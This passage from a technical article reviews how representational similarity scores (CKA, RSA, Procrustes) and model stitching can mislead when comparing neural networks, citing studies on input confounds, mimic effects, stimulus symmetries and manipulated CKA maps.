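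The filters alone prove little, because rotation doesn't affect CKA and two layers can carry the same information with different filters. The probes are better evidence. Photographs vary mostly in broad areas of light and dark, which almost any filter passes on, and CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most. That would explain how the scores could be high while the details useful for classification differed. The scores do show that all three networks preserve the coarse arrangement of the images, but not that the networks have learned similar or equally useful features, though Davari and colleagues say researchers often assume this.

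### Subtracting the input similarities

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed to remove the inputs' contribution by regression before comparing the networks:

1. Make a table K₀ of the similarities between the raw inputs, with the same measure that the score uses for the networks: inner products for linear CKA, Euclidean distances for RSA.
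2. For each network's table K, find the multiple of K₀ that fits it best. The multiplier is α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩.
3. Subtract that multiple, which leaves the residual table K − αK₀.
4. For CKA only, repair the residual table. After the subtraction it may have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have, so set those to zero and rescale the rest.
5. Compute CKA between the two repaired tables, or the rank correlation between the two residual tables for RSA.

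The corrected scores still ignore rotation and uniform scaling. To see what the subtraction does, suppose again that both networks' tables correlate at 0.9 with the input table. If they correlate with each other at 0.81, the inputs account for all of it and the residuals correlate at 0. If they correlate with each other at 0.90, the residuals correlate at (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.47. (This assumes that the tables have mean zero, and it leaves out the repair in step 4.)

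Cui and colleagues' results before and after the correction were as follows.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between two random networks, first layer | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| CKA between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, first layer | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Share of trained pairs that CKA separates from random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of trained pairs that RSA separates from random pairs | 0.02 | 0.25 |
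| Rank correlation of CKA with the similarity of languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation of CKA with the similarity of image styles | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation of differences in CKA with differences in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The first two rows come from a demonstration on 20 photographs. The random networks were copies of a pretrained ResNet-18 with heavy noise added to every weight. Ordinary CKA was higher between these random networks than between a pretrained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10, and the correction reversed that order.

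A score of 0.43 is still high for two random networks. Some of it may be chance, given only 20 images, and some may come from the shape of the nonlinearity. In a wide random layer of ReLU units, inputs at right angles get a cosine similarity of about 0.32 instead of 0, and opposite inputs get 0 instead of −1. The curve relating input similarity to output similarity is the same for every such layer, and subtracting a multiple of the input table can't remove it. Two infinitely wide random layers would have identical residuals, so their CKA would be 1 both before and after the correction. However, Cui and colleagues tested curved terms in their own networks and found that they did not improve the fit.

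For the next two rows, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet-trained network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In each of eight blocks of layers, they calculated the proportion of these pairs that scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Corrected CKA detected essentially all the trained pairs in the first four blocks and none in the last four, for an average of 0.50. Ordinary CKA detected none in the third and fourth blocks. The absence of detections in the last four blocks may be correct, because the two datasets contain different categories. Regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the input table improved detection in those blocks, but Cui and colleagues warn that this discards what the earlier layers have computed.

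The correction made the most difference when the comparison covered several datasets. Cui and colleagues took a language model trained on 100 languages, with more data in English than in any other, and fine-tuned separate versions to judge how similar two sentences are in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected the model to change most for the languages least like English. Ordinary CKA tended to show the opposite, with a surprisingly high similarity between the original model and the Russian version. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the Russian test sentences, which made the two models' representations look alike. The corrected score followed the expected order, although four languages make a small test.

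The correction matters much less within one dataset. In the last row of the table, all the scores came from the same CIFAR-10 photographs, and the improvement was tiny. Cui and colleagues accept that ordinary CKA can be meaningful in such cases and expect the corrected version to lead to similar conclusions.

### Whether to subtract them at all

Similarities between inputs are part of the structure of the world, and the Platonic hypothesis predicts that networks converge on that structure. If two networks both represent two photographs of the same beach as similar, it may seem odd to discard that agreement because the photographs also have similar pixels. Cui and colleagues concede a related point about neuroscience, where they say the input structure can be "a feature that should not be removed".

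But an untrained network preserves these similarities too, so this agreement doesn't show that learning has brought networks together. Showing that would require finding more similarity between trained networks than between untrained ones of the same design and width on the same inputs. Reporting the untrained score is a simpler control than regression, and it also accounts for the effect of a shared nonlinearity.

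Regression can also remove similarity that comes from learning. Photographs of ships often have blue backgrounds, so a network that has learned to group ships will have a table that partly matches the pixel table. The regression removes all of that match, so the corrected score is too low if the network would have grouped the ships even without the similar backgrounds.

A vision model and a language model take different inputs, so there is no single table of input similarities to subtract when comparing them. Pixel similarities can raise the score only to the extent that photographs with similar pixels also have similar captions. The inputs are therefore a weaker explanation for agreement between these models than for agreement between two image classifiers.

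### Different features that vary together

The choice of inputs can also make trained networks look alike when they have learned different things. Suppose one network represents only the shape of objects and another only how shiny they are. If the test images show light bulbs, glossy balloons and dogs, both networks will represent the bulbs and balloons as similar to each other and different from the dogs. The RSA score is then high, although the networks share no features. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect.

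Their simplest simulation has two systems, one that compares points by distance and one that compares them by their angle as seen from the origin. The researchers first drew 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). The centres of these clusters are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the clusters, and the systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. The researchers then kept the same systems but used clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation was low.

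They then tested real image classifiers. They trained one network, VGG-16, on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how far apart it placed the ten categories. They added one pixel to every photograph for other networks of the same design, at a position that gave away the category. In one version, they searched for ten positions whose distances from each other matched the first network's distances between categories, with a rank correlation above 0.90. In two other versions, the distances between positions were unrelated or negatively related to the first network's distances.

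All the networks trained with the extra pixel classified photographs perfectly when it was present and little better than chance when it was absent, so they relied on it almost entirely. The ordinary network ignored it. Yet when the positions matched, RSA between the ordinary network and the pixel network was about as high as between two networks trained normally. It was much lower with the other two arrangements or when the pixel was absent.

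A similar test compared networks with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images in eight categories, and the test used a patch of 5 × 5 pixels instead of the single pixel. A network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

These results show that RSA can be high without shared features, but the researchers searched for positions that would make it high. A natural confound would have to produce matching distances by chance, although ten categories have only 45 pairwise distances to match, and eight have 28.

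In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, without a search and without consulting the brain data. They used 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects. The positions followed the obvious hierarchy, with all the animate categories near each other and the faces closer to each other than to the bodies. On average across five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. With random positions, the match was significantly worse.

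This is the most worrying result for the use of RSA on natural images, because many features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so networks that rely on different features could arrange the categories in the same way. Cui and colleagues' correction would not work here, because one pixel hardly changes the distances between whole photographs. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that such confounds explain any published result.

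On one philosophical view, the high scores are correct, because what a state represents depends only on its relations to the system's other states. Two systems with the same pattern of distances between their states represent the images in the same way, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that, even on this view, the conclusion holds only for the images tested, because the same two networks score high on images with the pixel and low on images without it.

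### Stimulus sets that separate the features

Because the score depends on the images, one possible remedy is to choose images in which the competing features do not vary together. Suppose a test set has 50 glossy balloons and 50 matt dogs, and one network separates images only by shape and another only by gloss. Their distance tables are identical, so RSA is 1.00. With 25 glossy balloons, 25 matt balloons, 25 glossy dogs and 25 matt dogs, RSA between the same two networks is −0.01.

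Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments of this sort, as well as "controversial stimuli", which are images chosen because competing models make different predictions about them. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict brain recordings. Brain-Score uses the same macaque data as the patch experiment. They found that a good part of the networks' success at predicting these recordings came from the images' backgrounds rather than the objects. The same kind of confound can affect both this prediction score and RSA.

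Using more images of the same kind is less likely to help. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* introduces methods that treat the test images as a random sample, so that a conclusion extends to the population they came from. These methods guard against an unlucky choice of images, but if shape and texture vary together in the whole population, they will also vary together in every large sample from it.

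*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) suggests that extra data achieves little. It simulated behavioural judgements from each of a set of models, then tested whether the evaluation could identify the model that had produced them. The evaluation identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with judgements on millions of image triplets. This evaluation also used a different method from RSA.

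Even with controlled stimuli, researchers can separate only the features they think of. Natural photographs have an enormous number of features and combinations of features, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that removes every unknown confound. A high score on well-designed stimuli can rule out particular alternative explanations, such as gloss or background, but not all of them.

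### Symmetric inputs and the opposite error

The structure of the inputs can also make a score too low. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have a symmetry, networks that do the same task equally well can have different similarity tables. The score then hides the networks' convergence, which is the opposite of the error that Cui, Dujmović and their colleagues describe.

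Suppose the inputs are directions on a circle and a layer has four neurons. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and that direction, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but if every input direction is equally common, nothing determines how the set of four is rotated.

Suppose network A's neurons respond most strongly to inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and network B's to inputs at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. We test both networks on inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

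- In A, each input activates one neuron, with a strength of 1. No two inputs activate the same neuron, so the inner product of any two is 0.
- In B, each input activates two neurons, with a strength of 0.71 each. Inputs that are 90 degrees apart share one of these neurons, so their inner product is 0.71² = 0.5.

A linear readout can recover any direction on the circle perfectly from either network, yet linear CKA between them on these four inputs is only 0.82. Shifting the preferred directions is not a rotation of the activations, so CKA is not invariant to it.

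The effect shrinks as neurons are added. Depending on the starting point, the cosine similarity of two inputs can vary by up to 0.5 with four such neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. But the effect stays large if each neuron responds to a narrower range of directions. Training can reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, the weights of 15 neurons lined up along four directions, and in another a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

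In a test with images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated the starting point of each network's preferred orientations. The further apart two networks' starting points were, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). The starting point had no clear effect on how well a network reproduced the images (a correlation of 0.03).

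Two such networks are equivalent only for tasks where orientation doesn't matter. Orientation does matter for telling a 6 from a 9, so in that task a difference in starting point may be a real difference in what the network can do. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that rotation changed the similarity tables of three standard image models, including ResNet-18, but they did not claim that the different tables were functionally equivalent.

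Cui and colleagues' correction can't in general remove this effect. A score that ignored the symmetry would remove it, but designing one generally requires knowing the symmetry, which is easy to identify for a rotated character and much harder for a collection of ordinary photographs.

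## Whether similarity scores track what networks do

The autoencoders with different starting points reproduced images equally well but had low CKA scores. The classifiers that relied on a single pixel had high RSA scores with a network that ignored it. In both cases, the scores did not match how similarly the networks behaved. To find out how often this happens, researchers have measured behaviour directly and checked whether similarity scores predict it.

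Two networks are functionally similar if they do the same things with the same inputs. The weakest version of this requires only that they reach the same accuracy. A stricter version requires the same answer to each input, including the same wrong answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on 20% of inputs if they never fail on the same one. An even stricter version requires the networks to match on inputs unlike their training data as well, such as blurred photographs.

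Functional similarity also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks. They prove that similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse does not hold. In networks trained to sort photographs into 100 categories, similarity was almost always higher when the task was to name one of 20 broader groups. Similarity on one coarse task is therefore weak evidence that networks share a model of the world.

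### Similarity and accuracy

Ding and colleagues followed their deletion and seed tests on BERT with a benchmark of 30,480 comparisons. In each set of representations, they used the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. For every other representation, they measured its difference in accuracy from the reference and its distance from the reference under CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes. They then calculated the rank correlation between the accuracy differences and each metric's distances. The correlation is 1 if a metric orders the representations exactly as the accuracy differences do, and about 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

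| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and seed | questions and answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: layer and seed | film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | trick sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
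| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: layer and seed | 100 categories of photographs (probe) | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: layer and seed | house numbers (probe) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: seed | corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no results for the image networks because they had more neurons than there were inputs. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes, which was often close to the best score and never far behind it. But its average correlation over the language tests was 0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and these differences are tiny compared with those between tests. The choice of score mattered less than what varied between the representations. Probe accuracy differs greatly between layers of BERT, and every score reflected this. When only the seeds varied, the correlations were much lower.

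The results on the trick sentences are encouraging. Ding and colleagues tested 100 copies of one BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on trick sentences, where overlapping words suggest the wrong answer. Similarity scores computed only on ordinary sentences still partly predicted which copies would fail on the trick ones. PWCCA predicted these failures best, although its sensitivity to seeds had counted against it in the earlier test.

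They present the tests with antonyms, numbers and corrupted photographs as a challenge set on which no score does better than chance. The evidence for this is clearest for the sentences with numbers, where the correlations at most layers were not statistically significant, possibly because accuracy varied less between these networks than it did on the trick sentences. The corrupted photographs account for 26,600 of the 30,480 comparisons, but those comparisons use only 100 networks with 14 layers each. Each distance is counted 19 times, once for every type of corruption, so the benchmark contains far fewer independent comparisons than its size suggests.

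A rank correlation also can't show whether scores are inflated. In each of the BERT tests, all the representations came from layers of the same width. If chance had raised every CKA score by about the same amount, the order of the scores would not have changed, and neither would their correlation with accuracy. Even a perfect correlation would show only that higher scores mean more similar accuracy within that set of networks. It would not show how much two networks with a CKA of 0.8 have in common.

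### Similarity and individual answers

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, used a stricter standard than accuracy. They compared 19 vision networks on 20 sets of images, which ranged from stylised and silhouetted objects to faces and flowers. They trained a linear classifier on a late layer of each network and compared the classifiers' confidence in each category, which categories they confused, and which images they got wrong. They then correlated the behavioural similarity of each pair of networks with its representational similarity.

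Procrustes had the highest average correlation with behaviour, at 0.70, followed by linear CKA at 0.66 and RSA at 0.53. Linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression on one network's activations predicts the other's, reached only 0.30, and CCA 0.22. The eight scores tested also included mutual kNN, which was not among the three that stood out.

These correlations may depend heavily on the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. The 19 networks included untrained versions of four designs. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks by 3.73 standard deviations, and the weakest behavioural measure separated them by 1.68. If four of the 19 networks were untrained, and Procrustes and behaviour agreed only on this distinction, their correlation would still be about 0.55, or 0.71 if behaviour separated the two groups by 3 standard deviations. So the reported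 0.70 could reflect little more than trained networks resembling each other in both representation and behaviour. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions and leave finer ones, such as those between different seeds, to future work.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested those finer distinctions. The benchmark covers 24 similarity scores, seven datasets and 14 network designs for images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). For two of its six tests, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and checked whether less similar representations went with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The results below are for one network design and one dataset each for images, text and graphs.

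| Score | Accuracy: graphs | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: images | Predictions: graphs | Predictions: text | Predictions: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

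The first four scores mostly tracked individual predictions better than they tracked accuracy. This makes sense because two networks can have the same accuracy but make different errors. But even the best correlations were moderate, and ten networks provide only 45 pairs.

Another test checked whether layers of the same network score as less similar the further apart they are. The remaining three used networks that Klabunde and colleagues had deliberately made different, for example by training them on partly random labels. One of these, similar to the single-pixel experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, compared networks that relied to different degrees on a shortcut, a feature added to the training data that reveals the label. In the test inputs, the shortcuts were assigned at random, so they no longer indicated the correct label. CKA separated the groups perfectly on the image network in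 the example, with a score of 1.00, but scored only 0.38 on BERT. With suitable inputs, CKA can detect that networks rely on different features, but it doesn't do so reliably.

No score was best overall. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and 11th for graphs, while Procrustes was in the top half for all three. The best score for images was Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mutual kNN. It divides the number of neighbours two networks share by the number that appear in either network's list. Neighbour-based scores may have done better in ReSi than in Bo and colleagues' study because ReSi compares networks of the same design and doesn't rely on a contrast with untrained ones.

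Better similarity scores may be possible. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) used new versions of CKA to achieve the best results so far on ReSi's accuracy and prediction tests for both text and images. Some versions compare inputs through chains of similar inputs instead of directly, and others combine several layers of each network into one table before comparing the networks.

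### CKA scores made to order

The benchmarks measure how scores and behaviour vary together among networks trained in fairly ordinary ways. Davari and colleagues investigated how far a CKA score can change while behaviour stays the same. They began with an image classifier that was right on 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images and computed its CKA map, a grid of the CKA scores between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to match a CKA map of their choice while still giving the original network's outputs. If accuracy fell too far, the procedure automatically put less weight on matching the map.

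| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |
| Pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword | 85.3% to 85.7% |

The maps closely resembled their targets, even when the targets were pictures. CKA with a Gaussian kernel was almost as easy to manipulate, though lowering it between all layers reduced accuracy to 84.3%. Davari and colleagues also altered ResNets two, four and five times the normal width so that their maps matched that of a normal-width ResNet. The maps lost the structures typical of wide networks, but accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

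To see how the network had raised its scores, they plotted the first two principal components of its last hidden layer. Some images from a single category lay far from all the others. The training did not specify this displacement, but it is the same kind as in their theorem about moving a subset of inputs. If several layers displace the same images, those images act as shared outliers and raise CKA between the layers, as in the example where one outlier raised it from 0.01 to 0.77.

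The experiment proves that behaviour does not determine CKA, since networks with nearly the same outputs can have high or low CKA between the same two layers. It doesn't prove that ordinary training produces such misleading scores, because Davari and colleagues had to reward the network for reaching them. They say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, but they advise particular caution with networks whose training procedure is unknown, such as many that people download. The changed scores did reflect changes in the layers' geometry, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the network now does something different.

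### When the task determines the similarity table

For simple networks, researchers can work out exactly when behaviour determines the similarity table. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden activations, and the second multiplies these by W₂ to give the output. The output depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, so many pairs of matrices solve the same task.

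Suppose the task is to return two numbers unchanged. Network A passes both through its hidden layer as they are. Network B triples the first number in its first layer and divides it by three in its second. The two networks give the same output for every input. If the test inputs are the corners of a square, A's hidden activations form the square from the first example in this article, and B's form the rectangle. The hidden layers therefore have a CKA of 0.78 and an RSA score of 0.56.

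The networks differ in the size of their weights. The squared weights add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 in A, and to 9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1 ≈ 11.1 in B. No network can do this task with a sum below 4, and every network with a sum of 4 has the same hidden layer as A, up to rotation and reflection. So if two networks solve the task with the smallest possible sum, CKA and RSA between them must be 1.

Braun and colleagues generalise this to any task such a network can learn. They divide the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four overlapping classes.

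| Class of solution | What it keeps as small as possible | Similarity table |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | can vary freely |
| Least-squares | the overall map, W₂W₁ | can vary freely |
| Minimum representation norm | hidden activations and second-layer weights | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | the weights of both layers | unique |

In the first two classes, the hidden layer has to preserve the information needed for the task, but can arrange it almost arbitrarily. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to place items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items in the shape of an elephant in the hidden layer, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

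In a test of RSA, networks drifted at random through each class of solutions. When either network came from a class with free tables, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. When both came from classes with unique tables, the score was constant. But it was below 1 for networks with the same function if one had the minimum representation norm and the other the minimum weight norm, because these two classes generally have different tables. RSA can therefore reflect function reliably only if both networks come from the same class and that class has a unique table.

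Even then, a perfect score doesn't guarantee that two networks compute the same function. Suppose network C has the same first layer as A, but its second layer reverses the sign of both numbers. C's weights are also as small as its task allows. Because the hidden layers of A and C are identical, every similarity score between those layers is perfect, but the networks' outputs are opposite. The score is correct about the hidden layers, but it doesn't measure what the next layer does with them.

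Whether real networks have unique tables depends on what training favours. Braun and colleagues found that a network doesn't need one to perform well on new data. Nor does it need one to be robust to noise in the inputs, because that noise passes through the overall map, which can be the same for many hidden layers. The effect of noise in the weights does depend on the hidden layer. The second layer multiplies any error in the first layer's weights, and the hidden activations multiply any error in the second layer's weights. The networks most robust to weight noise therefore keep the second layer's weights and the hidden activations small, which puts them in the minimum-representation-norm class.

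Some common training methods, such as weight decay, also favour small weights. This may explain why separately trained networks often have similar tables, and it gives some reason to trust comparisons between networks trained in the same way. But Braun and colleagues' full classification covers only two-layer linear networks. They showed similar freedom in a ReLU network that recognised handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image.

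They also changed the similarity table of a ReLU network without altering its outputs, for example by adding neurons that have no effect on the next layer. Such changes could make networks look more alike than they are. Adding the same unused neurons, with strong enough activations, to two unrelated networks would bring the CKA between them close to 1 without changing either network's outputs.

Networks with the same function can also look different. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost identical output probabilities and still have very dissimilar representations. Yamins and Nayebi describe pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function, yet the linear CKA between them tends to 0. Once they remove redundant features and arbitrary differences in scale, CKA is 1. A possible real case comes from *Information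 Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that predict the properties of materials. Two of them, MACE and ORB v2, had a CKA below 0.4 in their final layers, although linear probes could read some properties about equally well from both.

### What a score implies about decoding

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) defend similarity scores by showing that the scores measure something about function. A later layer or another brain region can easily use any information that a weighted sum of neurons can extract. So we can compare two networks by training such a weighted sum, called a linear decoder, on each and checking whether the decoders produce similar results.

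Give each input a target number, and write z for the list of targets. A decoder for network A chooses weights w so that its readout, Xw, matches z as well as possible, minus a penalty on large weights. The best weights are proportional to Xᵀz. The readout is therefore proportional to XXᵀz, which is the network's Gram matrix multiplied by the targets. Likewise, the readout from network B is proportional to YYᵀz. If the targets are random, with equal variance and no correlation between inputs, then

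average over z of ⟨XXᵀz, YYᵀz⟩ = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩

The right-hand side is the numerator of linear CKA, and the denominator only rescales it to between 0 and 1. So CKA is the average agreement, over random targets, between linear decoders trained on the two networks. Penalizing the size of the readout instead of the weights gives mean squared CCA by the same argument.

To see the penalty's effect on the square and the rectangle, let the target be the sum of the two features. The decoder for the square gives the features equal weight in its readout. The decoder for the rectangle gives nine times as much weight to the first, because a stretched feature can be read with smaller weights, which lowers the penalty. The cosine similarity between the two readouts is (9 + 1) / (√2 × √82) ≈ 0.78, the same as the CKA score. Without the penalty, decoders would recover the target perfectly from both networks,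 which is why CCA is 1.00.

This result makes CKA easier to interpret, but the decoders it describes are unusual. They behave like regression with an extremely heavy penalty, so they miss low-variance features that a normal decoder could easily read. The targets are also unusual because they are random. Two photographs of the same dog are as likely to get opposite values as equal ones, whereas most real tasks give similar inputs similar answers. And an average over all targets can be high even if the networks differ on the one that matters. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead choose targets to suit the comparison.

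They also prove that two networks with a small Procrustes distance must have similar readouts on average, after suitable normalisation. The converse holds only if the difference between their Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. In the earlier example of two networks that share one strong direction and differ in 99 faint ones, the difference is spread over 198 directions. The Procrustes distance is 1.00 and the typical distance between readouts is only 0.07, both on scales from 0 to 1.41. This explains how CKA can be 0.99 when the Procrustes overlap is 0.50. The readouts agree because they depend almost entirely on the strong direction.

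Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. They measured how much of each layer's variance they could reconstruct from the other, and whether one network's later layers could work with the other network's activations after a simple translation. As reconstruction in both directions approached 100%, the chance that the translated activations kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 100%. But many pairs kept that much accuracy with much poorer reconstruction, since the networks only had to share the information relevant to the task.

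In the fully connected networks among these, CKA closely followed how well one layer could reconstruct the other through rotation and scaling alone, with an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for RSA and 0.65 for SVCCA. CKA was a good substitute for measuring reconstruction in these trained classifiers, but it isn't in general. In the example with one strong shared direction, CKA is 0.99, but rotation and scaling can reconstruct only 25% of either network's variance.

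## Model stitching and how it can mislead

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, whereas probes, decoders and reconstruction measure what researchers can extract from it. Researchers join the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another and check whether the combination still works. If it does, the two networks seem to have interchangeable representations where they are joined, regardless of their CKA score. But stitching can also produce false convergence, because the combination sometimes works when the networks have little in common beyond the number of categories they distinguish.

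### The procedure

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general tool for comparing networks. The sender network supplies the early layers, and the receiver network supplies the late layers.

1. Train both networks, then freeze them so that their weights no longer change.
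2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender up to its chosen layer, and keep everything in the receiver after its chosen layer.
3. Put a small new layer between the two parts, which converts the sender's activations into inputs of the right width for the receiver.
4. Train only this stitching layer, usually on the data and labels of the receiver's task.
5. Measure the stitched network's error on test data and subtract the error of the intact receiver. The difference is the stitching penalty.

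If the receiver misclassifies 5% of images with its own early layers and 8% with the sender's, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that the receiver is at least as accurate with the sender's layers as with its own.

In a fully connected network, the stitching layer is a single matrix. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid, and each position in the grid has a list of numbers, one per channel. The stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the list at every position by the same matrix. It can mix channels but can't move information between positions. If both layers have 64 channels, this matrix has 4,096 weights. For Transformers, researchers apply the same matrix to every token. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) describes how others have extended the method to language models, in one case by joining GPT to BERT.

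Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching disregards differences that don't matter for the task. In their example, 1,000 neurons that each output random noise are added to a representation. Suppose the original layer has 64 uncorrelated neurons, and the old and new neurons all have the same variance. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA between the original layer and the enlarged one is √(64 / 1,064) ≈ 0.25. The stitching layer can give the new neurons a weight of 0, so the penalty is 0.

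Stitching can also detect differences that CKA misses. Shuffling the positions in a convolutional layer's grid only reorders its neurons, so CKA stays at 1 if each neuron is treated as a separate column. But the shuffle destroys the spatial layout that later layers use, and a 1×1 convolutional stitching layer can't restore it.

### Why the stitching layer has to be weak

A sufficiently powerful stitching layer could learn the task by itself, as long as the sender's activations retained some information about the input. The stitched network would then succeed however badly the sender had organised that information. With no stitching layer, even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail the test. A single linear layer is a compromise between these extremes.

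To check whether their stitching layer was weak enough, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. A low penalty would have meant that the stitching layer and the receiver could solve the task from almost any representation. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the penalty was high when they stitched at late layers but low at the earliest ones. As with a high CKA, a low penalty at an early layer is therefore no evidence that training has made two networks more alike.

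The same control shows why researchers don't simply retrain all the late layers. When Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained 164-layer network and trained the rest from scratch, the network could look as good as one with trained early layers. However, making the stitching layer slightly stronger, with convolutions of up to 9×9 instead of 1×1, barely changed the error when stitching two trained networks.

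### Low penalties where CKA varied widely

Bansal and colleagues wanted to test whether all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. Their main results were as follows.

| Networks compared | Stitching penalty | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random seeds | up to about 3 points | varied, sometimes near 0 |
| Supervised and self-supervised training | up to about 5 points | 0.35 to 0.9 |
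| Sender trained on more images than the receiver | negative | as low as 0 |
| Sender wider than the receiver | negative | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The seed comparison included small and large ResNets, a plain convolutional network and a Transformer. The self-supervised networks learned their features from unlabelled images, and only a final linear classifier used labels. The CKA range in that row comes from one pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10, and that pair had a penalty of at most 3 points at any layer.

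Bansal and colleagues conclude that CKA often misses convergence because it is sensitive to differences in directions irrelevant to classification. Their example for networks that differ only by seed is the large ResNets that Nguyen and colleagues studied. The low CKA scores for those ResNets probably did understate what the networks shared, given the effect of the dominant images.

They also tried senders trained on worse labels. One had learned only to tell animals from objects, and others had learned from partly or entirely random labels. Roughly the first half of each sender's layers still worked in a receiver trained on the correct ten categories, except when all the sender's labels were random. The negative penalties seemed to show that better networks learn better versions of the same features. For example, the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver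 trained on 10,000.

### How alignment limits the stitching error

Stitching and similarity scores are mathematically related, but only in one direction. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove an upper limit on the stitching error for linear stitching layers. Their inequality can be rearranged as

√(stitched error) ≤ √(receiver's error) + κ × √Ã

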